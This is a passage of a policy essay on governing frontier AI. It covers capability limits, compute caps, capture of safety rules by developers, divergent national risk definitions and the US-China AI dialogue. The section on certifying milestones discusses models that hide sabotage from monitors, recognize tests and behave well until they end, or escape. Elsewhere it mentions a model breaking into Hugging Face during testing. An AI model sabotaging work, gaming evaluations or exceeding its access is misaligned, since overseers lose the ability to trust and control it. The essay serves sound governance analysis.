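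As thezvi reads a graph from OpenAI, pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time came from post-training and the move to models that reason before answering. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go more than a small margin below GPT-4's pretraining score, they could still have built most of what OpenAI released through late 2025.

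The limit might work better now, because OpenAI's pretraining scores began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3. But Larsen and colleagues think current pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. That system could then design stronger successors despite the limit.

Developers could also go on finding better training methods without using them. If the limit later rose or a company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The methods could also be stolen, and Stein-Perlman expects that a theft by China would probably end the agreement.

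Larsen and colleagues still support the current perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that it would gain some time, that auditors would probably catch the worst cheating, and that developers could improve the standard later. They would prefer that it also restrict research into new pretraining methods. Manheim would start by stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules.

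### Limiting research instead of models

Stein-Perlman's preferred alternative is to cap the computing power that developers spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work. Each company would log what its chips were doing, who started the work and which data or model it used. It would then sort the work into categories, such as serving customers or safety research, and might publish the totals every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals.

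In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. The cap would force it to move much of that 64% to customers and safety work. In their summary of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to put lasting rules in place.

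If governments capped the share of computing power that companies use for research, they would not have to guess which perplexity score is dangerous or revise the cap every time models improved. But the cap would allow more research as companies bought more chips. A company that cut its research share from 64% to 16% and then quadrupled its computing power would be doing as much research as before. A cap in fixed units of computing power would solve this, though it would be harder on a company that had started small.

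Better methods would also weaken the cap. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, who thought perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was a better basis for slowing AI than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. A research cap would slow the experiments that lead to those gains but not stop them.

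Auditors would also have to decide which work counts as making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that this is hard to define precisely and that many cases are borderline. For example, a tool for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count such work toward the cap. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the total error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

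Stein-Perlman's second choice is to make developers wait before using new models for their own AI research, as Amodei has proposed. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on AI R&D compute to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would have more effect over time.

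Both rules depend on knowing what companies do with their chips. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Governments could therefore start requiring audited records of chip use before they settle on a cap, a waiting period or a perplexity limit.

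### Who certifies that a milestone has been met

Under Pachocki's plan, someone would have to decide when monitoring had improved enough for developers to go past a limit. Larsen and colleagues note that his essay does not say who. The developers would be a poor choice. Rivals have a reason to expose one another's violations of most rules, but if they were all waiting at the same limit, they would all gain from declaring that monitoring had improved enough.

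Dividing the work as the ozone treaty does would fit better. A technical panel could test the new monitor and publish its findings, and governments could then vote on whether to change the limit. The panel would need access to the models, and it would need rules that keep developers' staff from deciding when their own employers could proceed.

The milestone would also need a clear test. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could mean any new tool, including one that works badly. A stricter milestone might require the monitor to catch nearly every sabotage attempt that testers hide in a model's work. If the monitor caught all of 300 randomly chosen attempts, the panel could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of attempts of the same kind. If it missed some, the panel would need many more trials to show the same thing.

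But a model's real attempts might not resemble the ones that testers invented. A model that recognized the test might also behave well until it was over. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and doubts that anyone soon will. If he is right, developers could stay at the first limit for years while pressure to accept weaker evidence grew. Writing the test before any model reaches the limit would make it harder to weaken later.

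### How to loosen a mistaken standard

Some standards will turn out to be too strict, or strict about the wrong thing. For example, a rule might require developers to monitor a model's written reasoning even though newer models do much of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. The monitor would catch little, but developers would still have to pay for it.

SOLAS lets a national authority accept different equipment on a ship if tests or other evidence show that it is at least as effective as what the rules require. The authority must report the details to the IMO, which passes them on to other countries. An AI treaty could use a similar clause to let developer B replace the old monitor with a better one without waiting for an amendment. The governments of developers A and C would see the evidence and could challenge it.

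SOLAS also lets authorities exempt ships with new kinds of features when certain rules would seriously impede research into them. Without such exemptions, a strict limit can prevent anyone from learning whether it is necessary. A licensing authority could likewise let one developer train a single model past the limit in a secure facility, with outside evaluators present, to find out whether the new monitors work. The risk would be greater than with an experimental ship, because a model that escaped could harm people anywhere.

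The ozone treaty allows exemptions for particular uses. Developed countries had to end most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, but after that their governments could ask each year for a set amount for crops that had no good alternative. The treaty's technical panel reviewed the requests, and the parties decided on them. American strawberry growers kept using the pesticide under these exemptions for about a decade, which gave them time to adapt but also shows how long a temporary exemption can last.

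Lifting a capability limit also needs care, because developers may have collected better methods while the limit was in place. Larsen and colleagues point out that lifting the limits gradually might prevent this stored progress from arriving all at once. If the first perplexity limit were 0.76, governments could allow 0.74 next and test the new models before deciding on 0.72. If the monitors failed, they could return to 0.76 for new training, but any model already trained at 0.74 would still exist.

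## Whether leading developers weaken the rules that bind them

A procedure that can tighten a standard quickly can often loosen it quickly too, so it matters who can influence the people who run it. Capture occurs when companies steer their regulator toward their own interests and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was normal, and that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that the rule moved away from it, and that the industry worked to move it.

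It is often easy to document the industry's efforts to loosen a rule but harder to show what the public interest required, because the original rule may have been a bad one.

### How a developer can influence a rule

Suppose a licensing authority is writing a standard for how developers A, B and C must test their models for biological-weapons risks. Developer A doesn't want to delay its next model and has several chances to weaken the standard before it takes effect.

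Developer A has better information than the authority and can use it to its advantage without lying. If its model looked dangerous on two tests out of ten, A could send the authority all ten results with a long technical note arguing that those two were unreliable, and the authority might not have the staff to check. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, expects regulators to rely considerably on developers' expertise even under a binding law, and asks how regulators could tell whether a developer had designed its tests selectively.

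A leading developer can also write the first draft of the rules, so that everyone else debates its categories. Anthropic did this with its 2023 safety framework. Other companies adopted similar frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Legislators probably got workable rules sooner as a result, but they also adopted the idea that each developer defines its own thresholds.

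A leading developer can pay four engineers to spend three years attending every meeting of the committee that settles a standard's wording, while a charity might manage one person part-time. Members settle much of a technical text before anyone votes, so the developer can have a lot of influence even if it has no more votes than the charity.

A can hire people who know the regulators. Cédric O, France's former digital minister, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral, and campaigned against strict EU rules for general-purpose models. Officials who hope for a job at A may also avoid annoying it, even if no one makes them an improper offer.

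If the draft is still too strict, A can threaten to leave. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that the California bill, which the governor later vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. It is hard to test whether such threats are serious, and a government with one large developer has more to lose by ignoring them than a government with ten.

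Finally, an international standard usually has to become national law before it binds anyone. This gives A a second chance to weaken the standard, with a government that may see A as a national champion. In November 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the kind of models that Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were building, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The Act still kept binding duties for the largest models.

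### How Anthropic revised its own policy

Anthropic has the longest record of safety rule changes of any developer. Its first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But Ayobami found that a footnote in the March 2025 version already made an exception, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached or approached a dangerous threshold without adequate protection.

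Anthropic dropped the general pledge in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but thought it better to break them openly than silently.

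Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July, contains three narrower promises. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could automate its AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
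| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of the promises to delay would apply if several developers were close together and one of them was careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover, and it has since delayed training a model. But nobody outside the company can hold it to a promise to consider pausing.

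Smaller revisions are easier to miss. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, after completing one round three days late. It said the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its next security level to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights, and eight days later it announced that it had activated that level. Anthropic argued that the danger at that level came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, which was more likely than a few employees stealing the weights. Both explanations are plausible and might have persuaded an outside rule-maker, but Anthropic did not need outside approval.

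The July 2026 revision concerned the threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to contribute to a doubling of the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI helped significantly. Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors kept overall progress from accelerating. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but it used a different measure and baseline, so the estimate does not prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. It does show that whether a model crosses depends heavily on the definition, which Anthropic writes and applies itself.

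Some changes made Anthropic's policy stricter. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The company also now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Its board and the trust must approve any report in which rivals' carelessness is a major reason for going ahead.

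Under California's SB 53, a large developer that revises its safety framework also changes part of what the law requires of it. The developer must publish a justification for the change but does not have to convince any official.

### How rival clauses spread carelessness

OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025 in its *Preparedness Framework*, under which it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

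OpenAI may soon replace this text. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. Lehane was still citing the framework in September as a reason the company would stop unsafe work, and no new version appears among the announcements from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page.

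The conditions limit how far OpenAI can weaken its rules, but those rules still depend on what the least careful developer does. Suppose the safeguards of developers A and B each stop a skilled attacker 99% of the time. An attacker who tries both has about a 2% chance of success. If developer C then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards work only half the time, the chance rises to 51%.

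If A now let its safeguards fall to 90%, the attacker's chance would rise to 55%. A could call this a small change compared with the damage C had done. B could make the same argument and raise the chance to about 60%. Both would still be much more protective than C.

If C then improved its safeguards to 99%, the attacker's chance of success would fall only to about 20%, compared with 3% if A and B had left theirs alone. OpenAI's framework has no rule for restoring safeguards after the rival improves, so one developer's temporary carelessness could weaken safeguards across the industry for much longer.

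Anthropic's second promise has a different weakness, because it depends on strong evidence about every competitor. If five competitors each had a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, and the chances were independent, all five would have them only 59% of the time. If each competitor with strong safeguards also had only an 80% chance of being able to prove it had them, the promise would apply 19% of the time. Adding more competitors would lower that chance further.

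Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because a company that promises to match its rivals gives everyone a reason to want a common rule. If an authority made every competitor adopt strong safeguards and published proof that they had, the same promise would require Anthropic to do at least as well, which could raise its own standards.

A common standard should not copy these clauses, though. If a licence excused A and B whenever C broke the rules, one violation would suspend the standard for everybody. The authority should instead penalize C and leave the duties of A and B unchanged.

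### The EU's code and its standards committee

The EU's code of practice changed while the companies it covers were commenting on it. Independent experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The third moved several risks to society, including large-scale discrimination, from the list that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider. Some members of the European Parliament complained that this draft had made testing for threats to democracy voluntary, according to Fortune.

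The final code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also tells them to look for others. The developers had pressed for a simpler code, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objected that developers got dedicated workshops with the experts in charge. But the experts had reason to meet them separately, because developers knew which requirements were feasible. Narrowing the list may also have made the remaining tests more thorough. The text moved in the direction industry wanted, but the public record doesn't establish that industry pressure caused the change.

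OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta would have had less reason to refuse if the developers had written the code to suit themselves.

The code has also made at least one developer address a risk it had set aside. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks because it thought the category did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's and the EU's requirements, includes harmful manipulation again. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and has not set detailed tiers for it like those for weapons and cyberattacks. The document's rules for accepting risk also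 make no exception for when rivals are careless.

Industry is more visible in the committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

These figures measure who attends, not who wrote which clause. Members join through national standards bodies, which cast the formal votes, and many of the people who understand AI systems work for companies. Still, a 55% share gives industry many chances to shape the wording before a vote. Even with that much industry participation, the standards were so late that the EU postponed the duties they were meant to support.

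### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In aviation, the problem was that Boeing checked much of its own compliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorize a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of an aircraft on the regulator's behalf. Boeing pays the employees who do this for its aircraft. When the FAA began certifying the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

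The MAX had new software that could push its nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it. During development Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still contained the lower figure. Faulty readings triggered the software on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

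Congressional investigators later found a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did this work. Of those who answered, 39% said they had seen potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2020 Congress tightened the system, in part by requiring the FAA to approve the employees chosen to do the work.

Delegating checks to manufacturers had worked for decades before the 737 MAX, and the FAA never had enough engineers to check everything itself. A safety authority for AI would also have too few. Boeing did not have to weaken a written standard, because the officials applying it did not know how the design had changed. Similarly, if A's staff certified A's models, A could pass a strict biological test by running it on an earlier version and not reporting what later training had added.

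A developer can also dismiss or reassign its own assessors. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, and a regulator would have the same difficulty if a licence relied on such a team.

### How American banks fought the Basel rules

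Banking shows how companies can weaken an international standard after countries have agreed on it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, wrote the Basel III rules to make banks rely more on capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The committee finished the last part of the rules in 2017. It has no legal power over banks, so each country must write the rules into its own regulations.

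In July 2023 American regulators proposed a rule that would have raised banks' capital requirements by about 16% overall and about 19% for the largest banks. Banks ran television advertisements against it, prepared to sue and argued that it would make loans more expensive. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michael Barr, outlined a revision that would raise requirements for the largest banks by about 9%.

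The regulators never finalized either plan. Under the Trump administration, Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, began work on a new proposal in 2025 and planned to publish it early in 2026.

The delay spread to other countries. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The EU postponed the part on trading risks to the same date. Regulators there had no equivalent of OpenAI's rival clause, but they acted as if they did, because they did not want their banks to face costs that American competitors avoided.

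Bankers had some good arguments. The 2023 proposal was stricter than the Basel text in places, and some Federal Reserve officials also had doubts about it. So although the lobbying is easy to prove, economists can still disagree about whether the first revision hurt the public. The effect on the common standard is clearer, because the largest financial market still had not applied the 2017 text eight years after countries agreed on it.

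AI has fewer companies to organize than banking, and those companies are more valuable to their governments. If Washington agreed to an international waiting period for new models, American developers could campaign against the domestic rule needed to put it into effect. Other governments might then delay their own rules, as Britain and the EU did in banking.

### Developers who asked for binding law

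Some recent behavior suggests that developers do not always want weaker rules. Lehane lists OpenAI's support for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois audit law and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. The company says the recent jump in capabilities led it to reconsider some of the California bills it endorsed in September. It also wants a legal duty to notify any organization whose protected systems a model breaks into during testing, which would have covered its own breach of Hugging Face.

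Anthropic has gone further in one respect by recommending in its policy that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate. Anthropic now makes these judgements itself. It also wants countries to harmonize the evidence they require, to avoid a race to the bottom.

Staff do not always share their employer's position. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Employees know what their company's tests found, so they can correct what the company tells officials if the law protects them when they speak.

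This evidence counts against the idea that developers will oppose every binding rule, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't try to weaken a strict one. Audits and incident reports are a small burden for a large developer compared with a three-month delay, and OpenAI's blueprint would not let CAISI block a model. A company can sincerely want a law and still use its influence to get the mildest version. Its stance may also change with the news, as OpenAI's did between 2024 and 2026, so legislators would be wise to put the duties into law while companies support them.

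Incumbents may also favor strict rules because the rules burden newcomers, as Stigler's theory predicts. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 20% at one earning $100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both propose rules that would apply only to the largest developers, which weakens this suspicion, but a newcomer would face the full cost as soon as it grew large enough to compete with them. An authority could reduce the problem by paying for the tests or by charging each developer in proportion to its revenue.

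### Remedies

Balanced voting is the simplest protection. American National Standards Institute rules normally bar any single interest group from holding more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard. On a committee of thirty that needed twenty votes to pass a text, developers with ten seats could not block it without an ally. They could still do most of the drafting, though, because the other members may lack the expertise to write an alternative.

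Public funding deals with that problem more directly. The EU already funds organizations that represent consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. For AI, the money would have to cover full-time engineers and access to models as well as travel to meetings. Otherwise, the public's representatives would be voting on requirements they could not test.

Publishing drafts and objections would make developers' influence visible. Members of the European Parliament could complain about the third draft of the EU's code because the experts had published it. An authority could require each developer to submit its objections in writing, with evidence, and then publish them with its own replies. If one developer claimed that a test was unreliable, its rivals' engineers and independent scientists could check the claim. Publication does not remove the advantage of greater resources, however.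 When American regulators took public comments on the Basel rules, the banks still had far more money and staff to write them than other commenters did.

The authority can also design part of the test itself. Ayobami points to American bank stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a recession. Before the 2008 crisis, banks chose the scenarios. Congress later had the Federal Reserve write them, though banks could still calculate the results with their own models. An AI authority could likewise write some of the questions in a biological test and keep them secret until each developer ran the test.

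The best evidence on remedies comes from an experiment on auditors that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

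The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. Rechecking would also be harder for AI. A second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney, but two teams may get different results from the same model even if both did their work honestly. With few qualified assessors, random assignment might send a developer a team that had recently worked for it.

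Anthropic's current arrangement gives its reviewers some independence. Anthropic picks them, but its trust must approve the choice. Neither the reviewing organization nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism as long as they don't disclose confidential information. But a full review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. A licensing authority could keep the conflict-of-interest rules, choose the reviewers itself from an approved list and pay them from a fee on every developer. It would also need the power to send a second team when the first report looked too favorable.

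## Whether governments mean the same thing by AI safety

Even an independent assessor needs to know what to look for, and governments disagree about that. China's word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and a national cybersecurity committee wrote both the country's AI safety framework and its safety standard for chatbots. Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their testing institutes in 2025. If a licence required only that models be "safe", the governments of developers A, B and C could each test for something different.

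### What each government counts as a risk

China's broadest list of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the cybersecurity committee published in September 2025. It covers technical faults in models, misuse, and wider effects on society. The dangers include people without expertise using AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern in the framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies, the framework also makes technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life.

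The framework is advisory, while the binding rules that Chinese companies must follow before they offer a chatbot to the public mainly concern content. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state, damages the country's image, undermines social stability, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. Companies must also prevent discrimination and keep minors from becoming dependent on their services. The measures exempt research that never reaches the Chinese public.

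In China, services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect that November, sets requirements for these services. An earlier version from 2024 listed 31 kinds of risk, starting with violations of core socialist values. The list did not include biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer, which included questions about China's political system and history.

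The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could seriously affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice has four mandatory risks and a longer list of others for developers to consider, including child sexual abuse material and harm to privacy, free expression and democracy. The EU leaves national security to its member states, and the Act does not cover AI built only for military use.

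The United States has the shortest list. When the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, it told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI must also look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' models, compare American and foreign AI, and guard against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

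Britain had renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute four months earlier. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still studies loss of control.

The table compares the Chinese documents, the EU's Act and code, CAISI's 2025 mandate and the British institute's remit. Where it shows "No", other laws may still cover the risk.

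| Risk | China | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Political content and social stability | Yes | Partly, as manipulation and harm to democracy | Partly, as foreign influence | No |
| Fundamental rights | Partly, as discrimination and privacy | Yes | No | No |
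| Child protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| National security | Yes | Partly, as public security | Yes | Yes |

All four name weapons and cyberattacks. They also come close to all naming loss of control, because Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has since said that talks with China could cover uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

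Governments have less in common on national security than the table suggests, because American and Chinese officials each see the other country's AI policy as a threat. The first edition of China's framework, in 2024, listed foreign restrictions on exports such as chips among the risks to AI safety, while the US government regards the same restrictions as protection.

Most of the overlap is also in documents that don't bind developers. China's framework is advisory, CAISI tests American models by voluntary agreement, and no British law makes developers submit models to the institute. The four governments agree on which disasters to study, but only the EU attaches legal duties to its list.

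### How different definitions obstruct a licence

Governments can set political tests that contradict each other. Suppose C's government requires a model to refuse at least 95 of 100 questions about C's leaders and past protests, while A's government treats more than 5 refusals of the same questions as censorship. No single version of a model can pass both. European officials could also treat the refusals as a risk to free expression.

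Governments already judge the politics of AI models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. Training a model to meet China's content rules probably makes it do worse on a test like CAISI's. The US government also judges the politics of American models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

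A developer could get around the conflict by selling one version at home that refuses political questions and another abroad that answers them. But the authority would have to test both for dangerous abilities. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, so a good result for the foreign version would not show that the domestic one was safe.

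Combining all the tests into one score would be worse. Suppose C's model resists 72% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon and 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and follows the political rules 99% of the time. Its average is 90%, so with a pass mark of 90% it would get a licence even though it helped with 28% of the biological weapon requests. Without the political score, its average would be 85.5% and it would fail. A licence could avoid this by requiring a separate pass for each danger and leaving political content to each country.

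Countries that share the aim of protecting children may still be unable to run the same test. A tester who asks a model for sexual images of children could commit a crime if the model produces them. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized testers check models for this legally. A tester in a country without such an exemption could not legally repeat the British test.

### Tests that governments keep secret

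Governments that worry about the same danger may still refuse to show each other how they test for it. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen covers the steps where most amateurs fail, so reading it would teach someone which steps matter. A cyber test could expose software flaws that a government's own hackers use.

A's government might therefore announce that C's model answered 4% of A's restricted questions, and C's government could not check whether the questions were fair. If the model also scored 4% on a secret test run by C's institute, the match would mean little, because one test might be much harder than the other.

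The institutes could compare the two tests without exchanging any questions. Each would run its own test on the same three publicly downloadable models. Suppose A's institute got scores of 30%, 50% and 70%, and C's got 10%, 25% and 40%. Both would then know that C's test was harder, and that 25% on C's test meant about the same as 50% on A's. Three models would give only a rough conversion, and either institute could lie about its scores. But a false score would be easier to spot if several other countries ran the comparison too.

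The institutes could also share a test that uses a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, such as helping a beginner grow an ordinary laboratory virus. The test would be useful only if models that did well on it also did well on the dangerous task, which the institutes would have to check privately.

### The US-China talks

The United States and China have begun to talk about testing. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The system would let each country flag incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The Manhattan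 talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

Bessent leads the dialogue with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, as part of the two countries' trade consultations. They held the first session during those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men are senior enough to make commitments. But either side could trade an AI safety measure for a lower tariff, or suspend the dialogue over a trade dispute.

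At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments published nearly identical descriptions of the agreement under different names, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents.

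"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the US and China had agreed to use it, while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference matters little in a press release, but a binding text would need to define the term, because a "super intelligence incident" could mean any accident involving AI or only one involving a system more capable than people.

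The United States and China haven't defined an incident either. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, both governments would probably agree that it counted as an incident. If a chatbot spread a rumor that brought protesters onto the streets of a Chinese city, Beijing might consider it serious and Washington might not.

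A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident could be just as embarrassing, and the country responsible for it may have the most reason to stay silent.

On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious plan. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could do this without giving away secret test questions, for example by explaining how many attempts testers make, what tools they give the model and how they deal with models that recognize they are being tested. Bessent did not propose a shared limit on risk and warned that the two countries'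 approaches would not always converge.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but the account contained no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

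The two accounts are compatible, since human control could include military decisions. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Human involvement could mean that a commander approves a whole operation or that someone approves every strike. Earlier US and Chinese positions on autonomous weapons suggest how differently the two countries might interpret it. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean approving each shot. At UN talks in 2018, China proposed a definition that covered only weapons that nobody could control or stop after launch, and few armies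 would want such a weapon.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" and wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreement on that would be much closer to a common standard than an alert system is.

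### Whether the overlap is enough

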